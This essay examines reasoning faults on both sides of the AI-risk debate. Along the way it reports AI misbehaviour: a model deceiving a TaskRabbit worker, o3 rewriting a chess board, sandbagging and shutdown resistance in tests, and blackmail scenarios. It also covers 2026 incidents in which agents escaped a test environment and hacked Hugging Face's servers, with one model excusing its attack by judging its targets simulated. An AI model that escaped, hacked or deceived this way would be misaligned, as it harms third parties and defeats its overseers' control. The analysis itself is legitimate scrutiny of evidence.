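- People often repeat the story that GPT-4 tricked a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.
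- A study of AI models cheating at chess counted some unexpected moves as hacking, although a model may simply have played badly. Summerfield and colleagues accept the charge against OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games.
- A study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, instructed or trained models to give wrong answers. The models may only have been doing what people told them to do.
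- Some researchers tell a model to finish its task at all costs and also to shut down, then report that it sometimes resists. A model might waver just as much between two desserts, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity.

Only the first example is strictly about cherry-picking. The others are about misinterpreting a result, which a researcher could do while reporting every run.

They make the same complaint about the blackmail test as Sacks, that the scenario pushed the model towards blackmail, but they draw a narrower conclusion. They say, correctly, that the test shows models can behave unethically but reveals little about how often they would do so elsewhere. Their general complaint about missing controls applies less well to this study, because Anthropic ran a version without the threat or the conflict. They acknowledge that not every criticism fits every paper, and they praise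 the control condition in another Anthropic study.

They recommend that researchers report how often a behaviour occurred alongside any striking example. They also recommend that researchers consider pre-registration, which means publishing the planned analysis before collecting the data. This is the most formal way for researchers to commit in advance to what evidence they will use.

They also answer several likely objections, including that anecdotes are good enough for people worried about the worst case. They reply with the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out. The player may be cheating or mistaken, and only a repeated pattern would show which. This is a good answer if the question is what an AI system tends to do, but a weaker one if the question is how much harm one failure could cause, since a successful attack on a hospital's computers would do the same damage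 whether or not the system ever repeated it.

Another objection is that apes' abilities stay much the same while AI improves quickly, and Summerfield and colleagues concede that the comparison fails in this respect. A careful negative result about a model from 2025 is only weak evidence about its successors. Summerfield and colleagues also write that "many" studies have these faults without saying how many, or out of what total, as their own standard requires.

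### Blunders and old scores

Risk sceptics can also be accused of cherry-picking when they list a model's blunders to show that AI is weak. A single blunder is enough to prove that the model makes mistakes, which matters a great deal to a bank considering using it. But blunders are poor evidence that the model can't do serious damage, because its capacity for damage depends more on what it can do at its best.

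OpenAI's agents blundered in their attack on Hugging Face but also showed real ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were trying to cheat on a hacking test. Many had found the right answer days earlier but carried on because they misunderstood how the company would score it. They got in one another's way, and their extra work didn't improve their scores. Yet they also ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. A list of only their mistakes could be long and accurate and still give a very poor idea of what they could do.

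Old scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, can mislead in a similar way. Summerfield and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task an AI system can complete on its own doubles every seven months. At that rate, systems two years newer would manage tasks about eleven times as long, so anyone quoting a two-year-old score would be describing a much weaker technology.

Risk proponents can also make this mistake. According to Lynch and colleagues, Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail test, so the 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4 is now an old score too. A fairer method for either side would be to choose the tests and a cut-off date first, take each leading company's newest model on that date, and report both successes and failures.

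### The break-ins of summer 2026

The summer's break-ins by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are a harder case, because nobody designed them to prove a point. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days after escaping from a test environment, and the figure of 1,200 refers to those that exchanged messages. Anthropic found its cases, all in hacking tests, by searching its records after OpenAI's disclosure.

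Sceptics stressed the purpose of the tests. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue?* that developers build such systems to get around restrictions and hack into servers, and he blamed OpenAI's "sloppiness". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said much the same in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, replied in the same article that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. Both points are true, and presenting only one would mislead readers.

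Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes people who dismissed the attack altogether, replying that it was a marketing stunt, that software has no intentions, or that the models were only echoing hacker stories from their training data. The last two replies are arguments about how to interpret the attack, so they aren't cherry-picking.

Risk proponents stressed what might come next. The investigator Ajeya Cotra called the attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and thought it might be the last one. Futrelle compared the incidents to cockroaches, since anyone who sees one probably has an infestation. The inference is sound for cockroaches because people know how they live, but for AI incidents it depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for others.

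The evidence for Futrelle's claim of an infestation is mixed. After its first disclosure, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts (records of what its models did) and found no further cases as serious as the four it already knew of. This counts against an infestation in those records, although Anthropic's first search had missed one of the four. But OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had also targeted RubyGems, a store of software code, which supports Futrelle's claim.

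A rate would help to separate a freak accident from a common problem, but it depends on the denominator. The figures in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and its September reassessment give very different answers:

| What the figure covers | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins among all transcripts in the widest search | 7 in about 481 million | About 1 in 69 million |
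| Break-ins among test runs in the first review, where Claude might have had internet access | 6 in 141,006 | About 1 in 23,500 |
| Severely harmful actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a simulated hacking task like the real ones | Not given | About 80% |
| Harmful actions by two later models in similar simulations | Not given | About 30% |

A sceptic could quote the first row and a risk proponent the third, both accurately. The first row is far too reassuring because it includes transcripts from many tasks unrelated to hacking. An initial scan flagged only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The best denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had a hacking task, a working internet connection and no easy way to finish inside the test. The simulations come closest to those conditions. However, the two later models took harmful actions only after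 describing their surroundings as simulated, so their rate may not apply when a model treats the target as real.

The 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face shared a message board and took up one another's goals, so their decisions weren't independent and shouldn't be counted as 700 separate pieces of evidence. OpenAI also found that 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. To estimate how often groups of agents break out, researchers would need to know how many comparable groups had faced similar tasks and how many of those had broken out.

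Anthropic drew too much comfort from one good run. In July it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, and noted that its newest model had stopped once it identified the target as real. It warned that this wasn't a controlled comparison, but still reported "cautious optimism". In September it reported that when it restarted that model from points in the same run, the model continued attacking in most of the new attempts.

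Anthropic therefore withdrew its July reading. It now blames recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. For example, Claude Mythos 5 treated the 2026 date on the systems it reached as proof that they were staged. The model chose evidence to fit its conclusion, much as Carter did with 1998.

A company can decide which records it will search and what it will publish before any accidents happen. Anthropic has promised regular reports on its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it includes and when. Outsiders will also need the number of runs behind each report to tell whether a longer list of incidents means worse behaviour or just more testing.

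## Impossible standards of proof

Someone sets an impossible standard of proof by demanding certainty before anyone acts, or by raising the demand each time someone meets it. An ordinary request for evidence makes clear what evidence would be enough, and someone could supply it in time to affect the decision. For example, an outsider who asks a company how many test runs produced a list of incidents is making an ordinary request, because the company can answer it.

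In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Sebastian Benthall (2026), who is sceptical about extinction but supports regulating AI, makes several ordinary requests. He defines risk as the probability of a hazard, multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is, and he asks risk proponents to specify all three. He asks how long AI agents would work unsupervised, how dangerously equipped they would be, and how they would kill everyone. If the answer is an engineered virus, nobody needs to build a superintelligence for disease specialists to study whether such a virus is feasible. Even for the fear that AI would dominate humanity, he names evidence that researchers could collect now, such as the history of domination among people and the weak points in AI's supply chains.

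### Proof of danger

In a June 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen asked two much-quoted questions: "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how we would recognise that we were entering a danger zone, and complained that risk proponents mostly left these questions unanswered, apart from saying "You can't prove it won't happen!"

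The complaint is fair, since nobody can prove that most imaginable disasters won't happen. The questions are reasonable too. But Andreessen didn't apply them to his own view. He wrote that AI has no goals and won't come alive "any more than your toaster will", and he named no observation that would change his mind.

Whether his demand is impossible depends on what test he would accept. If he would accept only a catastrophe, nobody could meet the demand in time. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say more clearly what they would accept in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. They agree that demanding direct evidence of an existing hostile superintelligence would be unreasonable. They ask instead for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, and they call a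 theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable".

Risk proponents can meet that demand, and Yudkowsky and Soares tried to. Their online appendix lists six kinds of behaviour they would expect if AI systems had "alien drives", including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery. Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are rare and distinctly human. They are disputing what the evidence shows, not refusing to look at it. However, they also argue that the evidence points against the theory, which is hard to reconcile with calling it unfalsifiable, because evidence can count against a theory only if the theory predicts something.

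The economist Tyler Cowen asked on his blog, Marginal Revolution (2023), for a refereed paper in a leading science journal, with "a formal model or calibration of some sort", showing that the risk from AI was fairly high. He listed three existing papers and said they didn't come close. In a podcast interview he compared AI with COVID and climate change, where anyone can inspect the models and test them against data. "Show us your models", he said, as quoted in *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*.

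Cowen granted that the claims might be true without a paper modeling the risk, and in the same month he wrote that he was all for funding AI safety, so he wasn't demanding certainty before anyone acted. But he asked what a young reader should infer from the lack of such a paper. The answer depends on how easy the model would be to build. If it were easy, people who thought the whole world was at stake would probably have built it.

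Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, agreed in a comment that Marginal Revolution reprinted that safety researchers had done too little to set out their arguments in formal papers. He knew of only one peer-reviewed paper making the case. But he doubted that a formal model would clarify much. He wanted to establish the danger as a credible hypothesis, which he thought would justify more research whether a reader put the probability at 10 or 90 per cent.

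Others thought the demand itself was mistaken. One commenter wrote that any mathematical model at this stage would be a "pretense of knowledge". Another, in the discussion of *Tyler Cowen’s challenge* on the forum LessWrong, imagined someone ten million years ago asking for a model of how the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten those of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and there was no trend in sloth deaths to extrapolate. The example illustrates that a danger can be real before anyone can model it. It doesn't show that AI is such a danger, because people can tell equally untestable stories about threats that never arrive.

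### Proof of safety

The opposite demand is that developers prove a system safe before they build it. On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No" to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* They think such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, because a proof applies to a description of a machine and the description may be wrong.

Their example is the rowhammer attack on computer memory. A circuit diagram may imply that no program can alter a protected memory cell, but an attacker who rapidly rewrites the cells on either side can electrically disturb the protected cell and change what it stores. They say they approve of justified risks. They compare AI to a car heading for a cliff, which the driver should stop at once, rather than to a car with faulty seat belts.

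The charge of demanding certainty therefore doesn't fit them, because if disaster is as predictable as they believe, even a lax safety standard would rule out building superintelligence now. But they don't say how much knowledge would be enough. The book also says that safety methods must work "on the first try" once an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone. Tests on weaker systems can't fully establish that the methods will work, so this requirement may be almost as hard to meet as a demand for proof.

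Barnett and colleagues reply that engineers usually make a technology safe by fixing problems in one version after another. They expect a long middle stage in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but can't take over the world, and they think developers can correct mistakes during that stage. The break-ins of summer 2026 partly support both sides, since the developers failed to prevent them but could study them afterwards.

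The Future of Life Institute comes closer to demanding proof of safety. Its statement calls for a ban on superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly backs the work. Geoffrey Hinton was among the signatories when it appeared in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Consensus is a lower standard than certainty, but experts' estimates of the risk differ so much that a sceptic could reasonably consider consensus unattainable for now.

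A sceptic who wants an expert consensus that AI is dangerous before governments regulate it is asking for something equally unlikely. While experts disagree, the sceptic's rule lets companies build AI and the institute's rule forbids it. The choice between them therefore matters a great deal, and more evidence about AI may not settle it soon.

In testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman in December 2025, Stuart Russell said the extinction risk people would accept as reasonable was "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports. He wanted confidence that the risk was no worse than the background risk from things like asteroids. He also said it was very difficult to put a reliable percentage on the risk from AI, so nobody could currently show that a system met his standard. But because he gave a number, readers can work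 out what the standard implies.

### Why the right standard depends on values

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* that otherwise has probability *p*. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. The precaution is worth taking if *p* × *L* exceeds *C*, that is, if *p* exceeds *C*/*L*.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy compare waiting for AI's dangers to appear with buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already in flames. If an extinguisher costs £50 and would prevent £50,000 of damage, it is worth buying when the chance of a fire is above 0.1 per cent. The buyer doesn't need proof that there will be a fire. The threshold changes with the size of the loss:

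| Loss compared with the cost of the precaution | The precaution pays if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| 1.05 times | 95% |
| 2 times | 50% |
| 100 times | 1% |
| 10,000 times | 0.01% |

The table can also be read in reverse, to find how large a loss a given standard of proof implies. Demanding 95 per cent certainty before acting implies that the loss would be hardly larger than the cost of preventing it, while refusing to accept a risk above 0.01 per cent implies that the loss would be 10,000 times the cost. Two people who agree that the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent can still disagree about a precaution if one thinks the loss would be 100 times the precaution's cost and the other thinks it would be twice the cost. They will probably also find each other's standards of proof absurd.

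This makes the warning sign hard to apply without taking a side. Andreessen expects AI to bring new medicines and rapid economic growth, so he thinks slowing it down would give up a great deal, and he would naturally want strong evidence first. He may be wrong, but a reader who calls his standard impossible may be disagreeing with him about how much a slowdown would give up.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to put figures on both sides of the calculation. He starts from the $10 million at which American policymakers typically value a life, which is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. By the threshold rule, a precaution that cost everyone a year's consumption would be worthwhile if it removed a risk of death above 1 in 180, or about 0.6 per cent. For comparison, the United States gave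 up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to COVID, which carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent, though Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

The threshold rule assumes that the precaution works. If it removes only half the risk, the threshold doubles. Jones allows for this by multiplying three numbers:

1. The effectiveness of spending. He assumes that spending 1 per cent more would cut the risk by at least 0.01 per cent of its current level, which gives a factor of 0.01.
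2. The risk of extinction, which he sets at 1 per cent.
3. The value of a life, which is 180 years of consumption.

The product is 0.018, so it could be worth spending about 1.8 per cent of GDP on reducing the risk. His full model, with more optimistic assumptions about effectiveness, gives 15.8 per cent. In most of the cases he tried, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year was justified even when he gave no weight to future generations. It wasn't justified when the risk was low and the spending did little to reduce it. Jones had to guess how effective the spending would be. He also took the probability of extinction as an input, so his formal model doesn't provide the demonstration of high risk that Cowen wanted.

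The rule also holds only if *C* includes everything people would lose by taking the precaution, and if money and lives can be measured on the same scale. A long pause in AI development might delay cures as well as profits. Jones cites his own earlier finding that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. That finding is compatible with his case for spending, in which he assumes that companies will develop AI.

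A further assumption is that the only choice is to act now or never act. If waiting would bring better evidence while there was still time to act, waiting could be sensible even when the probability was above the threshold. This is the best argument for asking for more research. However, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect certain risks, and that industries have delayed regulation by demanding such a standard. The paper still supports gathering evidence, and proposes 15 goals for regulators that would help people find and study it.

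Their proposal suggests checking whether people who ask for more evidence also support the measures that would produce it. A sceptic who demands proof of danger but doesn't want outsiders to test the systems has made the demand much harder to meet. What counts as evidence also matters. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts predictions grounded in technical methods and historical experience, as well as harms already observed. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues would have policymakers set such predictions aside.

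Russell's limit looks very strict by the same arithmetic. At $10 million each, the lives of 8 billion people are worth $80 quadrillion, and a hundred-millionth of that is $800 million. Banning a system just above his limit would be worthwhile only if a year without it cost the world less than $800 million. Hardly anyone who expects superintelligence would value a year of it so low. A defender of the limit could add the value of future generations, or reject the cost calculation altogether and argue that companies have no right to impose even a small risk of death on people who haven't agreed to it.

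### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

Including future generations can make the loss *L* so large that *C*/*L*, the probability needed to justify a precaution, approaches zero. A person could then seem to justify almost any precaution against almost any imaginable threat by describing a large enough disaster.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses a modest version of this reasoning in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, although he had worried more about climate change and remains very uncertain about AI. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The calculation is correct if he means 0.1 percentage points, and it includes only people alive today.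 But the 0.1 is an assumption that the founders of almost any project could make about their own work, and nobody could check it.

One reply to the general objection is that precautions can also carry small chances of vast losses, such as the nuclear war that Yudkowsky was willing to risk, so the same reasoning can support opposite actions. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the value of reducing extinction risk may be large without being overwhelming, and that the case for reducing it is stronger when the risk is lower, as Harris explains in *Summary*. If humanity faces grave dangers in every century, surviving one of them secures less of a future than it seems to.

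Many risk proponents, including Yudkowsky and Soares, also deny that they are relying on tiny probabilities. *The basic argument for AI safety* argues that reasonable uncertainty should leave at least a 1 per cent chance of superintelligence within five years. A commenter replies that the chance for any given decade should start far below 1 per cent and rise only with evidence. That is a fair starting point, but the rapid improvement of AI systems is such evidence. Jones's calculation avoids the problem differently, by using a 1 per cent risk and counting only people already alive.

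### Moved goalposts

Readers can check a charge of moving the goalposts without agreeing about values, provided that the accused person stated the original standard in advance.

Raising a new objection after hearing an answer counts as moving the goalposts only if the person had said that answer would be enough. Gowers describes arguments about AI risk as having layers: the first objections that come to mind, the usual replies, the replies to those, and so on. Someone working through the layers honestly will keep changing objections.

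In response to Cowen's challenge, a reader built a simple model in which AI systems at first become better aligned, then rapidly less so once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. The reader sent it to Cowen and reported that he agreed it was "cool, but not actual evidence". The reader also called the model "too simple to treat as strong evidence". Cowen was applying the standard he had already announced, although he can look like a sceptic moving the goalposts because he had asked for a model and then seemed to want evidence as well. He had asked from the start for a refereed paper, and the models he held up for comparison had been tested against data.

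Somebody also opened a prediction market on whether Cowen would publicly acknowledge, by 15 October 2023, that an actual mathematical model of the risk existed. The deadline was useful, but the outcome depended on Cowen's own judgment. If he had quietly raised his standard, the result would have shown only that nobody had met it.

On the other side, Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of refitting their theory to the evidence. They say that the two men did not predict today's language models or how easy it would be to make such capable systems friendly, and then claimed that their theory had been compatible with these developments all along. This would be a serious fault, but they quote no early statement that friendly behaviour at this level of ability would count against the theory, and they allow that the original claims may have been too vague. Vagueness is also a weakness,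 but it is different from setting a standard and then dropping it.

In neither case is there a written standard that the accused person later abandoned. Sceptics and risk proponents could make future charges much easier to check by naming, in advance, a result that would change their minds, a date, and a judge from neither side.

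## Conspiracy claims and hidden interests

People on both sides of the dispute over AI risk accuse their opponents of hidden motives. Sometimes they mean only that a speaker has an interest, such as shares in a company that regulation would hurt. Sometimes they mean that the speaker is secretly coordinating with others, and sometimes that a plot explains everything, including facts that seem to contradict it.

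Only the belief in an all-embracing plot is a warning sign of denialism. A vested interest is only a reason for caution, and coordination is sometimes real, as it was in the Whitecoats scheme. Suppose a critic says a company is paying a scientist to play down a danger, and the company's accounts then show no payment. A critic with an ordinary suspicion would become less sure, but a conspiracy theorist would take the missing payment as proof that the company hid it well, so no evidence could clear the scientist.

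Benjamin Dow, who studies belief in conspiracy theories at Southern Methodist University, makes a similar distinction in The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip* (2026). He defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation that attributes events to a secret plot among powerful people with malevolent aims. Such a theory can be true, but he thinks it becomes a problem when its believers will consider no other explanation, especially if they dismiss contrary evidence or reinterpret it as further proof. For example, he thinks it reasonable to suspect AI companies of withholding information, but it goes much further to believe that they are building AI to abolish jobs and make everyone dependent on a universal basic income.

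A reader can apply the first part of this test to a single article by checking whether it considers any explanation other than the plot. The second part is harder, because a short post rarely shows how its author would respond to contrary evidence.

Dow also says that people are drawn to such theories because they want to make sense of uncertainty, to feel secure and to belong, and that AI tends to stir all three needs. This may well be true, but the same needs could draw people to a conspiracy theory that happens to be correct.

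### The tobacco campaign

The cigarette companies are the standard example of real coordination. In mid-December 1953 the heads of all but one of the major American companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, alarmed by two studies that linked smoking to lung cancer. They hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. PBS's *A Council of War* describes two of the firm's memos, which Congressman Henry Waxman later released. In the first, dated 15 December, the executives ask for a campaign that is "entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature". In the second, dated 24 December, the firm calls the link with cancer "a serious problem of public relations".

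The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009) quotes another of the firm's memos, which records an agreement that no company would suggest in its advertising that its own brand was less likely to cause "you-know-what". This is striking evidence of coordination, because competitors normally advertise any advantage they have.

On 4 January 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. It presented the link between smoking and lung cancer as unproven and called for more research. The industry kept to this "open question" position for more than forty years. It also set up joint bodies, including one that later became the Council for Tobacco Research, which funded "special projects" to produce favourable results and witnesses for lawsuits. The companies created a separate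 research centre for second-hand smoke to give their work "the appearance of independence".

All of this was more damning because the companies did not believe what they were saying. They acknowledged as fact in internal papers that smoking causes disease. In company records quoted in *Fake News*, an unnamed author at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" and described doubt as the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind.

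These papers became public through a leak and lawsuits. According to the UCSF Library, which keeps the archive, an anonymous whistleblower copied a few thousand pages of Brown & Williamson documents in 1994. One set reached Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, who gave it to the library. The company sued to have the material removed and lost. In 1998, settlements with American states required tobacco companies to release millions more documents, and the library's archive began with 40 million pages.

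The federal government used such documents in a civil case against the industry. The trial lasted nine months, with live testimony from 84 witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had run a racketeering enterprise to deceive smokers, and in 2009 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld most of the decision. Kessler rejected the accusation that the companies had deliberately held back feasible designs for less harmful cigarettes because the government hadn't proved it, though a believer in an all-embracing plot would probably have assumed it was true.

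The tobacco companies also accused their critics of plotting. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* reproduces 1969 Brown & Williamson papers that describe attacks on cigarettes as part of "a sinister formula that is slowly eroding American business". This is a clear case of what Diethelm and McKee call inversionism.

### Rival comparisons with tobacco

In 2018, there was little sign of a tobacco-style campaign about superintelligence. Sceptics weren't buying advertisements, much of the debate took place in peer-reviewed journals, and few people attacked the scholars who were worried. Oren Etzioni's article about his survey of AI experts quoted a comparison of Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump, but Etzioni added an apology for the personal attack. Only two of the 45 projects then trying to build artificial general intelligence dismissed concerns about its dangers.

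But the conditions for such a campaign already existed. Some of the world's largest corporations were developing AI and had the money to fight regulation that threatened their profits. Company leaders such as Mark Zuckerberg had expressed doubts about the danger, and the uncertainty about superintelligence was likely to last. Some academics also had a reason to play down grand predictions, since earlier ones had failed and AI research had lost funding as a result. A researcher who remembered those cuts might have wanted to protect the field's reputation, or might have learned to distrust such predictions.

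Some writers think AI companies have copied the tobacco industry and are hiding the danger of catastrophe. A May 2023 Jacobin article, *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco's Playbook*, accuses them of infiltrating the universities that study AI, "with little regard for the potentially catastrophic downsides". The article draws on a 2021 paper recommended by Max Tegmark, a physicist who has campaigned for a pause in AI development.

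In *We've been here before!* (2026), cognitive scientist Olivia Guest compares AI companies with the tobacco industry without relying on claims of catastrophe. Guest argues that AI companies are "knowingly" misleading the public and fund researchers whose conflicts of interest often go unacknowledged. The evidence about tobacco is detailed and includes a ten-year campaign in which Philip Morris promoted "sound science" to create controversy about environmental toxins. For AI, Guest cites *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a 2021 paper that compares technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's.

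Such funding establishes an interest and may influence which questions researchers ask. But to show that AI companies knowingly mislead people, a critic needs evidence of what those companies privately believe, and cigarette makers' records can't provide it. Guest sees no reason to assume that the AI industry differs from its predecessors. That is a fair reason to investigate AI companies, but it isn't evidence of what an investigation would find.

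Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making, argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026) that AI companies have reversed the tobacco industry's method. He points out that cigarette companies called for more research into present harm, while AI executives talk about future extinction. Even the nuclear industry, he writes, has always played down its catastrophic risks.

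Much of Kayser-Bril's evidence is about timing. A 2016 American government document on AI risks and a 2021 European Commission one didn't mention the collapse of society. In spring 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, executives signed open letters about losing control of civilisation and the risk of extinction. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning and then praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to water down much of the AI Act.

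This sequence would make sense if the companies had used talk of extinction to distract politicians, but also if politicians had noticed how quickly AI improved between 2021 and 2023. Kayser-Bril offers no internal documents that would show which explanation is right. He also sees duplicity in executives calling for a moratorium in March 2023 when none of them stopped work. That inference is weak, because a company can sincerely want everyone to stop and still be unwilling to stop alone.

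He is more careful about claiming that the executives coordinated. They may have agreed on the strategy in a secret meeting, he writes, but "more likely" they saw that the story was powerful and pushed ahead. He also reports that experts for Meta and YouTube recently used the tobacco industry's old argument in court, claiming that the evidence was too weak to blame the two companies' products for addiction. So an industry could plausibly demand more evidence about one harm while drawing attention to another.

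*Jacobin* has published both theories, since Richard Seymour's 2026 article there described the warnings as a sales pitch. Different people wrote the two articles, so neither has contradicted himself. But a reader who believed both could explain anything a company said, treating reassurances as concealment and warnings as advertising. To keep a suspicion from becoming an all-embracing conspiracy theory, an accuser has to say which statements would count against it.

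### The marketing theory

Alexander describes and then rejects three main versions of the theory that companies promote fear of AI for profit. In one, the fear advertises how capable their products are, because an AI that could kill everyone could certainly run a business. In another, it distracts people from present harms such as plagiarism. The most popular version is regulatory capture, in which the companies hope the government will trust a few large firms with AI and ban everyone else.

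If companies had invented the danger, one would expect the people who profit from AI to be the most worried. Alexander shows that many people outside the companies are worried too. He cites a 2024 survey of mostly academic researchers, in which 72 per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, while Yann LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, isn't worried.

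Alexander overstates the point when he writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, because Hinton had worked at one until he resigned. But his resignation is some evidence of sincerity. Alexander also mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

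The fears are also older than the companies. In October 2013 Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, took part in a discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to prevent a superintelligence from destroying humanity. The record runs to 62 pages. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed yet, and Amodei didn't work in technology. In 2017, when he worked at OpenAI, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that companies might neglect safety in a race to develop AI first, and that he hoped they would cooperate.

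Amodei also hired Page Hedley that year as a policy adviser at OpenAI. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI companies to avert a "catastrophic" arms race. He later told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise more money and win. This is one person's recollection of an argument, but it suggests that not everyone at OpenAI saw the warnings as good for business.

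The equivalent of the tobacco papers would be a memo in which the leaders of an AI company admitted that they didn't believe their own warnings. The evidence from 2013 and 2017 suggests that at least one leader did believe them. This is a strong objection to the claim that the companies invented the danger, but a much weaker one to the claim that they exploit it, because a person can sincerely hold a belief and still notice that it is good for business. A belief from 2013 also doesn't explain why an executive chose to publish a warning in a particular week of 2026. Alexander therefore goes too far in calling all the marketing stories "clearly false".

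In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, defends a version that doesn't depend on motives. He accepts that the danger may be real, but argues that the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not", because AI is enormously expensive to build and investors will pay for it only if they think it is extraordinarily powerful.

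Researchers could test this claim about the warnings' effect by measuring whether the warnings attract customers or investment. Some of Serazio's own evidence raises doubts that they attract customers. He calls AI "deeply unpopular", and the themes he found in more than seventy AI commercials included empowering entrepreneurs and saving time. If threats of extinction won over the public, companies would presumably put them in their advertisements. Investors may respond differently.

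### The dispute of September 2026

Officials and company executives had questioned the motives of AI safety groups well before September 2026. Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that in October 2025, David Sacks and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, suggested that some safety advocates were acting in their own interests or those of their billionaire backers. The groups replied that Silicon Valley was trying to intimidate its critics.

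On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a series of posts on X. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He anticipated the marketing theory and wrote "This is not a marketing stunt." Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct.

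Coxon's financial interest seems to have pointed the other way. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that he left two months before he would have gained the right to his stock options. People rarely give up that much money for something they don't believe. But someone who resigns publicly may also have non-financial interests, such as gaining fame or standing in a movement.

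Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, accepted that Coxon was sincere. But in Goertzel (2026), *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, he described the resignation as part of a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy". He blamed a network around effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long funded work on AI risk. He wrote that Coxon had belonged to it before working at either company. Goertzel can make this accusation of coordination without denying the danger.

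*Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026), in the technology publication Pirate Wires, gave more specific evidence. It cited unnamed sources who said that DEY., a public relations firm with many clients in AI safety, was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had said he wasn't working with any third-party organisations. One source said the firm had also arranged interviews for Nate Soares in advance, to coincide with Coxon's resignation. If the sources are right, Coxon's denial was misleading and other people knew of his plans. That would damage his credibility about the publicity much more than his credibility about AI, since a sincere whistleblower might also want help with the press.

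An Issues & Insights editorial of 15 September went further, arguing that in public relations "there are no accidents" (reproduced in Welborn, 2026, *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?*). The editorial reasons that somebody must be behind any story that suddenly becomes a hot topic, so the panic over AI "can't be organic".

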